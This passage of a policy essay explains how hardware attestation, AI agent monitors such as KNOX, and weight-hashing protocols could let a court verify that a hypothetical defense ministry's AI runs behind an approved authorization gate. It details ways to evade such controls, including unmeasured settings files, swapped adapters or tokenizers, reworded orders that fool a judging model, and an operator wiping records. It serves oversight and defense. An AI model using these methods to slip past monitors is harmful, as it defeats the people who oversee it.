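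Few judges could check a report without this kind of help. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do its own checking. An IETF working group is writing a common format for reference values and manufacturers' statements, but it was still a draft in early 2026. For now, an audit office that oversees several ministries with different hardware would probably need separate tools for each manufacturer.

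### TPMs and confidential virtual machines

A TPM keeps records well, but it doesn't protect the gate once the gate is running. An administrator with full control of the operating system might alter the program in memory, and the registers would stay the same unless something measured the change. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM also relies on other software to send it measurements. The audit office needs reference values for everything beneath the gate, including the server's firmware and any hypervisor, and that list can be long and change often.

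A confidential virtual machine reduces all of these problems, because the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and takes the initial measurement itself. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), AMD trusts a cloud provider only to keep the virtual machine available, and assumes the provider might run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, or start the virtual machine from an altered image. In the example, the ministry is in the provider's position. The audit office no longer has to include the hypervisor or the server's main firmware in its list of trusted software.

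#### Intel TDX

A virtual machine that uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) has one register for its initial contents and four that its software can extend later. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists the first as read-only, so nothing inside the virtual machine can change it. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the other four start at zero, and each extension replaces the old value with the SHA-384 hash of the old value joined to the value that the software supplies. A TPM extends its registers in the same way but with a shorter hash.

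According to enclaive, the virtual machine's firmware measures configuration data into the first of these four registers, and the kernel and its start-up settings into the second. None of the registers covers the gate unless someone writes a step that hashes it and extends a register with the result before the gate starts. If the ministry's developers never wrote that step, the engineer's changed line would not change the report, and every value would still match. This mistake is probably easier to make than any cryptographic one, and an expert can find it by reading the start-up code.

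Intel's process for signing the report has an extra stage. Intel (2025) describes the steps:

1. The virtual machine asks Intel's TDX software, which runs beneath it, for a report, and supplies some data of its own, such as the nonce.
2. The processor adds a tag to the report using a secret key. Only the same processor can check this tag, so the report is not yet any use to an outsider.
3. The virtual machine passes the report to a separate protected program, which has the tag checked.
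4. If the tag is correct, that program copies the measurements into a new report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

A complete check therefore has to cover Intel's software as well as the gate. Intel can also replace its TDX software while virtual machines keep running. The report gives two version numbers for that software, one from when the virtual machine started and one from when the report was made. The design is based on the assumption that these updates only ever install a more secure version, and an overseer who relies on the report accepts that assumption too.

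#### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's technology is called SEV-SNP. A separate security processor measures the virtual machine as the hypervisor loads it into memory, one block, or page, at a time. According to Edgeless Systems, the rule for each page is:

new value = H(old value ‖ page ‖ information about the page)

The measurement stops when the virtual machine starts. Enclaive notes that the virtual machine can then request a signed report at any time, whereas AMD's older versions allowed attestation only at launch. A judge could therefore send a new nonce mid-trial, but the main measurement in the response would still describe the virtual machine as it was at launch.

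This measurement does not cover data the virtual machine later reads from disk, unless the initial contents already fix what that data may be. Products that use the same AMD technology, SEV-SNP, differ greatly in how much they measure. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes a measurement of the initial memory and the initial state of the virtual processors. In Edgeless Systems' product, the measurement covers the kernel, its start-up settings and a small initial file system, and a separate field in the report holds the hash of a policy file. Secret Network says that the measurement for its confidential virtual machines also includes the main file system and the file that lists which applications to run. It is therefore not enough for the ministry to say "We use SEV-SNP attestation", because in some setups the report would not change if an engineer altered the gate.

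SEV-SNP can also combine measurement with code signing. Before launch, someone can sign a statement of the expected measurement. The security processor compares this with the measurement it calculated and stops the launch if they differ. Every later report includes a hash of the signer's public key, so the audit office can see whose approval the launch depended on.

### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

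The ministry's planning model would do most of its calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs). The main processor's encryption does not cover the GPUs' separate memory. If the audit office checks only the main processor, an altered or insecurely configured GPU could expose the model's data or change its results.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, has a confidential mode to deal with this. Gloria Z writes that each chip has its own identity, from which it creates a signing key, and a built-in root of trust that measures the GPU's firmware. The GPU and the processor can also encrypt the connection between them.

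The audit office then has two reports with separate certificate chains, one leading to Nvidia and the other to Intel or AMD. It needs to know that both describe the same server. Otherwise, the ministry could pair a processor report from the planning server with a GPU report from an untampered machine elsewhere.

Secret Network's product links the GPU's report to the virtual machine's report by putting the same nonce in both. The virtual machine's report holds the nonce in a data field, along with a fingerprint of the certificate that secures the machine's network connections, and the processor signs that report. The verifier checks the signatures on both reports and confirms that the nonces match. To show that both reports are new, the nonce should be the audit office's own random number or a value that the virtual machine calculates from it.

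The matching number shows that the software in the virtual machine selected that report as the one for its GPU, but it does not prove that the GPU is physically connected to the server. An altered program could have requested the report from a GPU in another building. The audit office therefore has to know that the software identified by the processor's measurement takes the report from the GPU it is using and refuses to run the model if the check fails.

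*RFC 9334* treats a server like this as a composite device, in which one component collects reports from the others and sends them all to the verifier. Its example is a large network router that is trustworthy only if every one of its slots is. Similarly, a server with eight GPUs needs eight good GPU reports.

Companies already sell much of this technology. In June 2026, Gloria Z reported that Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent offered confidential virtual machines, and that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, were using designs based on them to keep people's AI requests private. She found that GPU support was less mature than processor support but growing. Frontier models are too large for a single TEE, so a ministry using such a model would have to connect several machines and check each one. A gate is a small program that can run on a single processor, so it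 is much easier to attest than the model behind it.

### What a valid report establishes

If the hardware works as designed, a valid report shows that a chip with a manufacturer-certified key signed a set of measurements after the overseer issued a particular nonce. It also shows that those measurements match the overseer's reference values for the software the machine loaded.

In the lawmakers' suit against the ministry, the signed report could prove that the planning server had loaded version 7 of the gate when it last started. It would not prove that version 7 handles approvals correctly, or that the deployment order passed through it before reaching the troops.

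## Whether the approved program controls every action while it runs

An unapproved order can reach the troops even if the server loaded the right gate. The ministry's network might have another route that bypasses the gate, or someone might alter the program after start-up. The measurements could match the reference values in both cases.

The gate needs to be a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a system against the rules. Anderson (1972) set out this idea for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US government's catalog of security controls now includes it and says the mechanism must be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing" (text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*). The catalog leaves this control out of all its baselines, the standard sets that agencies start from, even the one for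 high-impact systems. A legislature that wants the ministry's gate to meet this standard should therefore write it into the statute.

Attestation helps most with the requirement that the gate be small enough to check, because a measurement identifies the exact program that reviewers need to read. It helps somewhat to show that the gate is protected from tampering, since a TEE keeps the server's administrator out of the gate's memory. It helps least to show that every action goes through the gate, because that depends mainly on the network around it.

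One way to deal with the network is to have the army's command terminals reject any listed order that the gate has not signed. The gate can create the signing key inside its TEE and include the public key in its attestation report. Someone with a maintenance account could still send messages over the network, but the terminals would not accept them as orders. Checking the terminals is probably easier than tracing every cable and account in the ministry. The signature has to cover the whole order, including the unit and the destination. If it covered only the request number, someone could get approval for an exercise in the north and then change the destination to the capital.

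### Tying a report to a particular action

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* deals with a commercial version of this problem. A company runs an AI agent, such as a Telegram bot, and advertises a guardrail, a filter that checks what the agent does. Customers can't see whether the filter is on, and the company doesn't want to publish the agent's private instructions.

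The proposed system puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program. The wrapper starts in a TEE and loads the private agent only after the TEE has measured the wrapper. The agent can reach a language model only through a small server inside the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. For each response, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The customer can recompute both values from the public code and the conversation.

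That second hash would help the judge in the lawmakers' suit. An ordinary report shows only that the ministry loaded the gate, but a report that includes a hash of one order and the gate's decision shows that the gate handled that order. The version that ran on Telegram hashed only the response. This would not be enough for a court, because the judge would have a signed "approved" without knowing what the gate had approved.

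The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the report 100 times, and the response 100 times. Verification caught every change. These results show that the researchers built the system correctly, but hashes and signatures are designed to catch exactly these changes, so the tests provide little evidence about cleverer attacks.

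The guardrails and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. For example, one guardrail took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The server cost 18.5 times as much, about 19 cents an hour instead of one, because the TEE had to hold a whole Linux system in memory and so needed a larger machine. These delays and costs would not matter for a troop movement that already has to wait for three officials.

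The guardrail's accuracy is a more serious limitation. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of chatbot conversations, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. A customer could therefore have valid proof that the filter ran even though it missed nearly half of the unsafe content. The paper warns developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. It adds that a malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and look for ways to trick it.

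The private agent is also a risk because it loads after the measurement. If it can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the report. The paper suggests limiting the late-loaded part to text the machine can't execute. The ministry could go further and keep its planning model out of the gate's TEE, so the model can only send requests to the gate.

### Recording every action and verdict

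A report on a single response does not show what else an agent did. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a four-step system that covers a whole task. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings where, under the European Union's AI Act, member states test AI systems before companies sell them.

1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the task should need, in order. KNOX turns this into a policy manifest, which also contains the applicable regulations, the conditions for stopping, and the system calls that the tools may make. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network.
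2. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. Only the executor reads outside material such as web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions.
3. A monitor compares each tool call with the manifest before the call runs. The hash of the proposed call, including its details, must equal the hash of the expected call at that point in the list.
4. The monitor records the call and its verdict and adds the record to a hash chain.

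The rule for the chain is close to the one that a TPM uses for its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ record number ‖ H(record))

A hash chain reveals later edits to a record, but not whether the whole history was invented. The trusted execution environment (TEE) therefore also signs a report containing the chain's final value and a hash of the record's overall structure. A regulator can check the full history against that one report.

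Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100. They created 400 test cases, ten for each of 40 applications such as Gmail and GitHub, and tried three executor models. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests did not involve real emails or purchases.

| What the monitor checked | How it decided | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
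| Tool calls | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| System calls visible to the monitor | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping conditions | Exact rule | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance with privacy law | Language model's judgment | 81.8% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

All four checks together added less than half a percent to the running time. This figure covers only what KNOX adds for checking, recording and signing, because Duddu and colleagues assume that the models already run in a TEE. They cite other benchmarks in which the overhead of the TEE itself is below 7%. The 25% to 38% in the guardrail experiment measures something different, so the two results are not directly comparable.

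The monitor also can't detect system calls that a tool taken over by an attacker makes from inside its own code. In a separate test of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the violations, but only 48% of the hidden ones. For each task, KNOX therefore sets up Linux kernel filters that limit the system calls, files and resources the executor can use. With the filters on, KNOX stopped every violation.

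The hardware's report covers the kernel and the start-up files, but it does not directly cover those filters, which KNOX creates anew for each task. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the report alone can't prove that KNOX installed them, and they suggest adding each task's filters to one of the TDX registers in future work. Later they write that a verifier can confirm that the kernel enforced a ban on network access, which is more than the current design supports. In the 100-case test, about a quarter of the protection came from these filters, which an overseer would have to take partly on trust.

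### Exact checks and a language model's judgment

The ministry's gate can use an exact rule to check whether an order carries three valid signatures, so every correct implementation gives the same answer. It is much harder to write an exact rule for whether a sentence such as "reposition the 4th Battalion for the holiday parade" describes moving armed units inside the country. A developer might be tempted to leave that judgment to a language model.

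KNOX's results suggest how risky this would be. With one of the three executors, the judging model let through 18.2% of the unlawful disclosures. If an official could reword a rejected order, and each wording had the same independent chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but an official with a private copy of the judging model could test wordings until one worked. Duddu and colleagues used a small judging model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Even so, a court could not infer from a good average score that the model was right about the order in dispute.

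Another danger is that KNOX blocks an action only if the judge model labels it "non-compliant". The model can also label an action "compliant" or "not applicable". A "not applicable" label calls for a manual check, but the privacy check does not hold the action back in the meantime. In the ministry, a troop movement described as a logistics exercise could easily get that label.

KNOX at least records which model made the judgment, what input the monitor gave it, and what output it returned. A court could have an expert examine that record and run the same model on similar orders. This is better evidence than an official's recollection, though the model may not give the same answer each time.

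A better solution is to avoid most of the judgments. The ministry could require every order to have a fixed form with a unit number and map coordinates. The gate could then look up whether the unit is armed and whether the destination is inside the border. If some orders still need a language model, the model should be able to add an approval requirement but not remove one. The gate should require all three approvals for any order it can't classify. Some harmless orders would wait for signatures, which seems acceptable for troop movements in peacetime.

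An exact check also depends on what the gate compares the action with. KNOX's perfect scores for tool calls show that the monitor enforced the planner's list, which a language model wrote. If the planner wrongly includes a step, the monitor will allow that step every time.

### When the operator wants to break the rule

KNOX protects against attackers who plant instructions in web pages and other outside material. Duddu and colleagues don't trust the server's operating system or hypervisor, which suits the ministry's case. But they treat the user's request as honest and assume the models come from trusted public sources. They also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and the ministry has that access because it keeps its own servers in its building.

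The biggest mismatch is that KNOX is good at keeping an agent to its user's instructions, whereas an authorization gate has to stop the user. Suppose an aide to the minister asks the planning model to move a battalion into the capital. KNOX would build the manifest from that request, so the movement would be on the list of expected actions. Unless the regulations in the manifest forbade it, the monitor would allow each step and produce an accurate signed record of an unlawful deployment. The ministry could reuse the monitor and the hash chain, but the rule about approvals has to come from the statute and be part of the measured software, where no request can change it.

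An operator could also destroy the record. If the machine crashes or the operator pauses it, KNOX discards the whole run, including any attestations it has produced. An official who saw that the monitor had blocked an unlawful order could switch off the server before it signed anything. To prevent this, the ministry's gate could send each verdict to the audit office before acting on it, and hold any listed order until it received a receipt. But a broken connection to the audit office could then delay a lawful order in an emergency. The statute would need to cover that case, perhaps with a backup server at the court.

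*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing AI systems in use. It finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but it rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. A defense ministry might well fit that description. But a minister planning an illegal deployment may not have the whole state's help, because the chip specialists and intelligence officers who could defeat the hardware might refuse or reveal the plan. A domestic court can also question those people under oath, which a foreign treaty inspector usually can't do. The gate is therefore likely to be more useful against a small group of officials than against a united government.

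### Settings that the measurement leaves out

Gloria Z argues that a measurement must cover everything that affects the system's important behavior, including feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. She considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

Suppose, for example, that the gate's list of approvers' public keys sits in a separate file that the server doesn't measure. An engineer could replace the legal directorate's key with one of their own. Version 7 of the gate would still require three valid signatures, but the engineer could supply one of them, and the attestation report would still match.

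The security firm Trail of Bits found gaps of this kind in a service Meta built to let WhatsApp users have AI summarize their messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them. The service uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's GPUs. Meta hired the firm to test it before launch, and six consultants examined it in February 2025. They had the source code and assumed that the attackers might be Meta's own engineers with physical access to the servers, which is close to the position of the ministry's staff.

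*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them high severity. Two of the eight involved data that the virtual machine used but did not measure.

In one flaw in Meta's system, the virtual machine read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. The file came from a disk that the server's operator supplied, and it could set environment variables. On Linux, one such variable can make a program load extra code as it starts. A Meta engineer could have used it to run malicious code with full privileges and send users' messages elsewhere, while the attestation report still matched the approved program. Meta fixed this by accepting only certain variables, with values of at most 50 simple characters.

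The other was a set of tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs, and the operator could supply its own tables without changing the measurement. The testers created a table for a fake device and used it to write a number they chose into the virtual machine's memory. Meta now includes a hash of the expected tables in the measurement, and the start-up software checks the tables against that hash.

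The testers also found that measuring only a file's contents may not be enough. For some private files, such as the AI's instructions, Meta hashed the contents in alphabetical order of file name but did not hash the names. Hess and colleagues rated this low severity. Meta had not fixed it by the final report, arguing that these files can't run code and that its internal controls limit the risk.

The same method could defeat an authorization gate. For example, a gate might have one file that lists a duty officer as the only required approver for exercises, and another that lists all three offices as required approvers for live operations.

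| Order in the hash | Approved file name | Altered file name | Contents in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exercise-approvers | live-approvers | Duty officer only |
| 2 | live-approvers | unused | All three offices |

The contents and their order are the same, so the hash is the same. But the gate opens the file called "live-approvers", and after the change a duty officer can approve a live operation alone. Including the file names in the hash would prevent this.

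Another finding shows that a machine can load the right check and fail to act on the result. A program in Meta's virtual machine compared the private files with published records. When the testers altered a file, the program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. The configuration ran the check before the service but didn't make the service depend on it. Meta corrected this and confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

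Several other serious findings concerned the people or programs relying on the reports. For example, WhatsApp's app did not require a fresh report, and the service did not verify the GPUs' reports. Meta fixed both, and in total resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. The audit describes the system in early 2025. Meta's technical guide to the service, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), reached a third version in October 2026, so the details may have changed.

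Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the basic approach works but that other developers are likely to make the same mistakes. If a company with Meta's resources made them, a ministry probably would too. A court should therefore want an independent expert to establish what the gate's measurement covers before giving much weight to a matching report.

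### Changes after start-up

Even a complete measurement can go out of date. Gloria Z points out that someone who takes over the kernel after start-up could alter programs, replace shared code or change settings.

The simplest defense is for the ministry to leave out software that an attacker could use and the gate's virtual machine doesn't need, such as remote login, a command line and a tool for installing software. Tinfoil's private AI service adds a small program that runs first, enforces the requirements in a measured settings file, and records the outcome in the signed report. The operator then can't change the settings without changing the report.

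But some settings have to change. If a new legal director takes office in March, the gate needs a new public key. The ministry could restart the gate with a new measured list, and the audit office would update its reference value. This is easy to understand and may be the best choice if such changes happen only a few times a year.

If restarting is impractical, the gate could accept a new list signed by an authorized person and extend a register with the list's hash before using the list. The register can't return to an earlier value without a restart, so the next report would reflect every list the gate had used since it started. An engineer could not add an accomplice's key for one night and remove the trace in the morning. AMD's main measurement stops at launch, so on AMD hardware the gate would have to keep its own running hash of these lists and put it in the report's data field beside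 the nonce. The audit office could rely on that hash only if the measured gate was written to calculate it correctly and nobody had taken over the gate since it was measured.

An attacker might also exploit a bug in the running gate, for example by sending a badly formed order that causes the gate to run the attacker's instructions. The files on disk and the measurements would not change, and the gate might sign false verdicts with its genuine key. Regular restarts would limit how long the attacker stayed in control, though the attacker could send the same order again. A small gate that accepts only one simple order format is safer because it has less code that could contain bugs.

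### Code review, formal verification and test commands

Code review can show what the program does, which attestation does not. An expert reads the source code and looks for suspicious steps or missing ones, such as the approval check that the NSA's alert-list program lacked.

Hess and colleagues describe a flaw that someone reading the source code could catch but ordinary testing would miss. A start-up program is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of a hash before it accepts a kernel. A malicious engineer changes it to compare only the first four, perhaps by editing a single number in the source code. If a tester tries a few wrong kernels, the program will almost certainly reject them all, because each has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching by accident. But the engineer can have a computer generate billions of altered start-up files until one matches.

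Formal verification can establish more than reading the program can. It uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The specification might require that the gate never release a listed order without valid, unexpired signatures on that order from three different offices.

A proof covers every case without anyone having to test each one. Suppose each of the three approvals can be missing, expired, forged, meant for another order, or valid. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, of which only one should open the gate, and a tester can try them all. But a hidden instruction might open the gate for order number 8,204,117 whatever the approvals are, and a tester would have to try every order number to be sure of finding it.

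Formal verification is realistic for a small gate with exact rules, but not for a large language model's judgment about what an order means. Duddu and colleagues suggest formally verified checks as a future replacement for KNOX's judging model. A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification. Even if the NSA had proved in 2006 that its alert-list program followed the agency's reading of the word "archived", the program would still have broken the court's order. The judge or the audit office should therefore approve the specification, which may be only a page long and much easier to read than the code.

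#### Test commands from the overseer

To check how the ministry has connected the gate to everything else, which neither review nor proof shows, the audit office can send its own test commands to the live system. Most of these should be listed orders with defective approvals, such as a missing or expired signature, and the gate should refuse them. Trail of Bits calls this negative testing and believes it could have caught many of the problems in WhatsApp's system. A test command without the legal directorate's signature would expose a gate altered to require only two approvals, whether the change was in the program or its settings. It would not expose an extra key that an engineer had secretly added, because the audit office would not have that key to try.

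The audit office has to plan for the gate failing the test, since a real order might then reach real troops. It could address the test order to a unit whose terminal its own staff control. But if that unit appears only in tests, an engineer could program the gate to work correctly whenever an order carries that unit's number. The test orders should look like ordinary ones, come from ordinary accounts, and arrive at unpredictable times. This may require a few officers in real units to know about the tests and hold back any test order that gets through.

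The number of tests matters as well. If a faulty gate releases a fraction p of the orders that it should refuse, the chance that it correctly refuses all of n tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a gate wrongly releases 5% of such orders, 59 tests would leave slightly less than a 5% chance of missing the fault. If it wrongly releases 1%, the audit office would need 299 tests for the same confidence. The calculation assumes that the test orders are as likely to trigger the fault as real ones. The tests give no protection against a fault triggered by a secret order number, which is a reason to do code review or formal verification as well.

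Some of the test orders should be valid, because a gate that refuses everything would pass every test that uses an invalid order, and officials would probably be sending their real orders another way. Each reply should also come with an attestation report that includes the audit office's nonce and a hash of the order and the verdict. The audit office would then know that the measured gate had made the decision, not another program the ministry had placed in front of it.

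The audit office should try to bypass the gate. With the ministry's cooperation or a court order, its staff could use a maintenance account to send an unsigned order straight to a command terminal. If the terminal accepts it, the gate does not control every action, even if every attestation report has been accurate.

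## Proving which model weights are loaded

A gate can pass attestation even when the model behind it is the wrong one. Suppose the audit office tests the invented ministry's planning model in spring and finds that it refuses to plan the arrest of lawmakers. In June an engineer replaces it with a retrained copy that agrees to. The gate is a separate program, so its measurement doesn't change and the attestation reports still match the expected value. The gate still stops the model from sending listed orders, but officials now have a detailed plan they can carry out by telephone.

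A swapped model can also weaken the approvals. Three offices must approve a troop movement, and busy officials will probably read the model's summary of an order before signing it. If the new model describes the seizure of a television station as a routine change of guard, the gate may collect three valid signatures from people who don't know what they are approving.

### How a machine measures a model

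A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released publicly, has about 8 billion weights, stored in 15 gigabytes of files. A weights hash is a measurement of those files.

The hardware's start-up measurement of a TEE often leaves the weights out, because the files are too large for the initial image. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had to copy the weights into their TEE after it had started. A measured program inside the TEE, here called the loader, therefore has to do the hashing:

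1. The hardware measures the TEE's software, including the loader.
2. The loader copies the weights into protected memory.
3. The loader hashes that copy and puts the result in the report's data field, along with the overseer's nonce.
4. The chip signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the software measurement first and the weights hash second.

The verifier needs both checks because an altered loader could report any hash. The order of steps 2 and 3 also matters, because if the loader hashed the files on disk and then read them again to run the model, an engineer could swap the files between the two reads.

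The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result, because hashing a large model for every answer would be slow. For each answer, it signs a statement that ties the model to the input, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each request) and the output. KNOX, the monitoring system for agents, also identifies its models by hashes of their weights.

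### What a weights hash can miss

The same weights can behave very differently depending on what surrounds them.

| Part | What it does | How an engineer could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to adjust the model | Load an adapter that removes the model's refusals |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Tell the model to call domestic deployments exercises |
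| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model reads, and back | Swap the entries for "north" and "south" |
| Inference code | Runs the calculation and selects each word | Replace the answer whenever a certain name appears |
| Conversation history | Supplies earlier messages as context | Insert a false message saying that the legal directorate has agreed |

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models commit publicly to nearly all of this, plus the number format and the rule for choosing among likely words. Song is concerned that a company might save money by secretly serving a smaller model, skipping some of its layers, cutting off the start of a long prompt or replaying an old answer. The ministry's engineers could use the same methods for political reasons.

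A statute that required the ministry to "attest the hash of the model" would be easy to evade. The ministry could hash the base weights, load an adapter that changes the model's behavior, and still comply with the wording. Compressed models have a similar weakness. They store each weight as a small whole number and keep separate scale factors for converting those numbers back. If the hash left out the scale factors, an engineer could edit them to change the model without changing the hash.

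A better method is to hash a manifest, a list giving every file's name, role and hash. The names and roles are necessary because a hash of contents alone doesn't fix which file the machine uses for which purpose, as the file-name flaw in Meta's service showed. The loader must also refuse any file that isn't on the list, since the manifest's hash doesn't cover an unlisted adapter.

Conversation history changes with each message, so it can't be on the list. The server has to hash it separately for every request.

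Hashes can also change when the model has not, as they would if the ministry stored the same weights in four files instead of two. The audit office needs a routine way to register such changes, or its staff will get used to ignoring mismatches.

### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A weights hash identifies a model, but the judge also wants to know whether anyone has tested that model. An ordinary test would require one side to give up a secret. The ministry won't hand over its weights, and the audit office shouldn't hand over its questions, because the ministry could train the model to answer them well. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by having both sides send their material to a TEE:

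1. The TEE starts from published software, creates a key pair and issues an attestation report that includes the public key. Both sides check the report before sending anything.
2. The ministry encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can open them. The audit office does the same with its test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test program and the model from interfering with the rest of the system.
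4. The TEE signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. It publishes the statement in a transparency log, a shared record in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions.

When the model is deployed, another TEE downloads the signed test result, hashes the model it has been given and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the tested model's. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the prompt, the weights hash and the test result. In the lawmakers' suit, the judge could learn that the model behind a disputed plan was the one the audit office tested in spring, and how it scored. Neither she nor the audit office would have seen the weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use for self-driving cars, whose operators could show a court after an accident that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

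In the paper's text, the signed statement covers the test result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function. A developer who copied the pseudocode would leave the result unsigned, and the ministry could then attach a better score to a genuine statement.

#### The cost of the prototype

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic requests.

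| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 |
| Four processor cores, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Eight processor cores, no TEE | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Four processor cores, with TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |

By the paper's own prices, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference and about twice as much as the same processors without a TEE. The paper gives the first figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processors without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on a GPU that supports confidential computing.

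A defense ministry could easily afford to use even the prototype. A large audit of 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take one machine about 63 days, though the audit office could divide the work among many machines. At less than two tokens per second, the prototype would be too slow for the ministry's everyday planning.

#### Compressed copies

Memory limits forced Schnabl and colleagues to use a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Quantizing a model changes its hash, so the protocol lets a TEE load the full model, compress it and sign a statement linking the two hashes. A company can then test the compressed model and deploy the full one.

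The signed link proves where the compressed copy came from, but compression might still change how the model handles an unlawful order. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, although some other settings also differed. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. An overseer should therefore be wary of relying on the link alone, and the audit office should test the exact version the ministry deploys.

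#### Following a model through later changes

The ministry will probably want to retrain its model from time to time, which produces a new hash and makes the old test result inapplicable. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that can follow such changes. Each of its reports names an operation and includes hashes of what went in and what came out:

- For retraining, the report covers the old model, the tokenizer, the settings, any training data and the new model.
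- For a test, it covers the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score.
- For an answer in a conversation, it covers the model, the tokenizer, the question, the earlier messages and the answer.

An overseer can link these reports wherever the output of one is the input of another. One report might show that the ministry made model B by retraining model A on a certain dataset, a second that B passed the audit office's test, and a third that B wrote the disputed plan. If the ministry retrained B again and deployed the result without testing it, the model hash in the third report would not match the one in the second.

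Chantasantitam and colleagues built the system on an Intel TDX machine with one Nvidia H100 and used models of up to 8 billion weights. The extra measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, not counting any slowdown from TDX itself. Some operations on large datasets were much slower. A dataset on an unprotected disk could change at any time, so the system hashes each record as it reads it. Calculating statistics for a collection of books took 577 minutes this way instead of 332. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it added only seconds.

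Like KNOX, the design does not cover physical attacks, such as swapping GPUs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still classes this kind of verification without direct access as an open problem, and mentions *Attestable Audits* among the methods researchers are exploring.

### Releasing the decryption key only to approved software

A hash of the weights lets an overseer detect a swap but not prevent one. Conditional key release can prevent some kinds of misuse. The ministry stores the weights encrypted, and a separate service called a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report meets agreed conditions.

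OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. It is for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own servers. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software that may open them. The company that built the model and the custodian who runs the broker, which releases the decryption key, both sign the policy. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a machine gets the key. The machine asks the broker for a nonce, which must appear in the reports from its processor and, where the policy requires it, its GPU. The processor's evidence also includes a measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signatures, certificates and freshness, and looks for revoked keys. If everything matches, it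 encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can open it, and someone who copied the machine's report couldn't read the key.

The authorization also expires. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the machine must renew it on a fixed schedule or stop running the model and erase the key.

For the ministry, the policy could list only software that sends every order through the gate. If an engineer then changed that software, the broker would withhold the key the next time the model started. The audit office would no longer have to notice a mismatch and persuade someone to act on it. But a failed connection to the broker could disable the planning model during a war, so the renewal period should probably be days rather than minutes. Key release also doesn't stop anyone from running unencrypted copies of the weights elsewhere.

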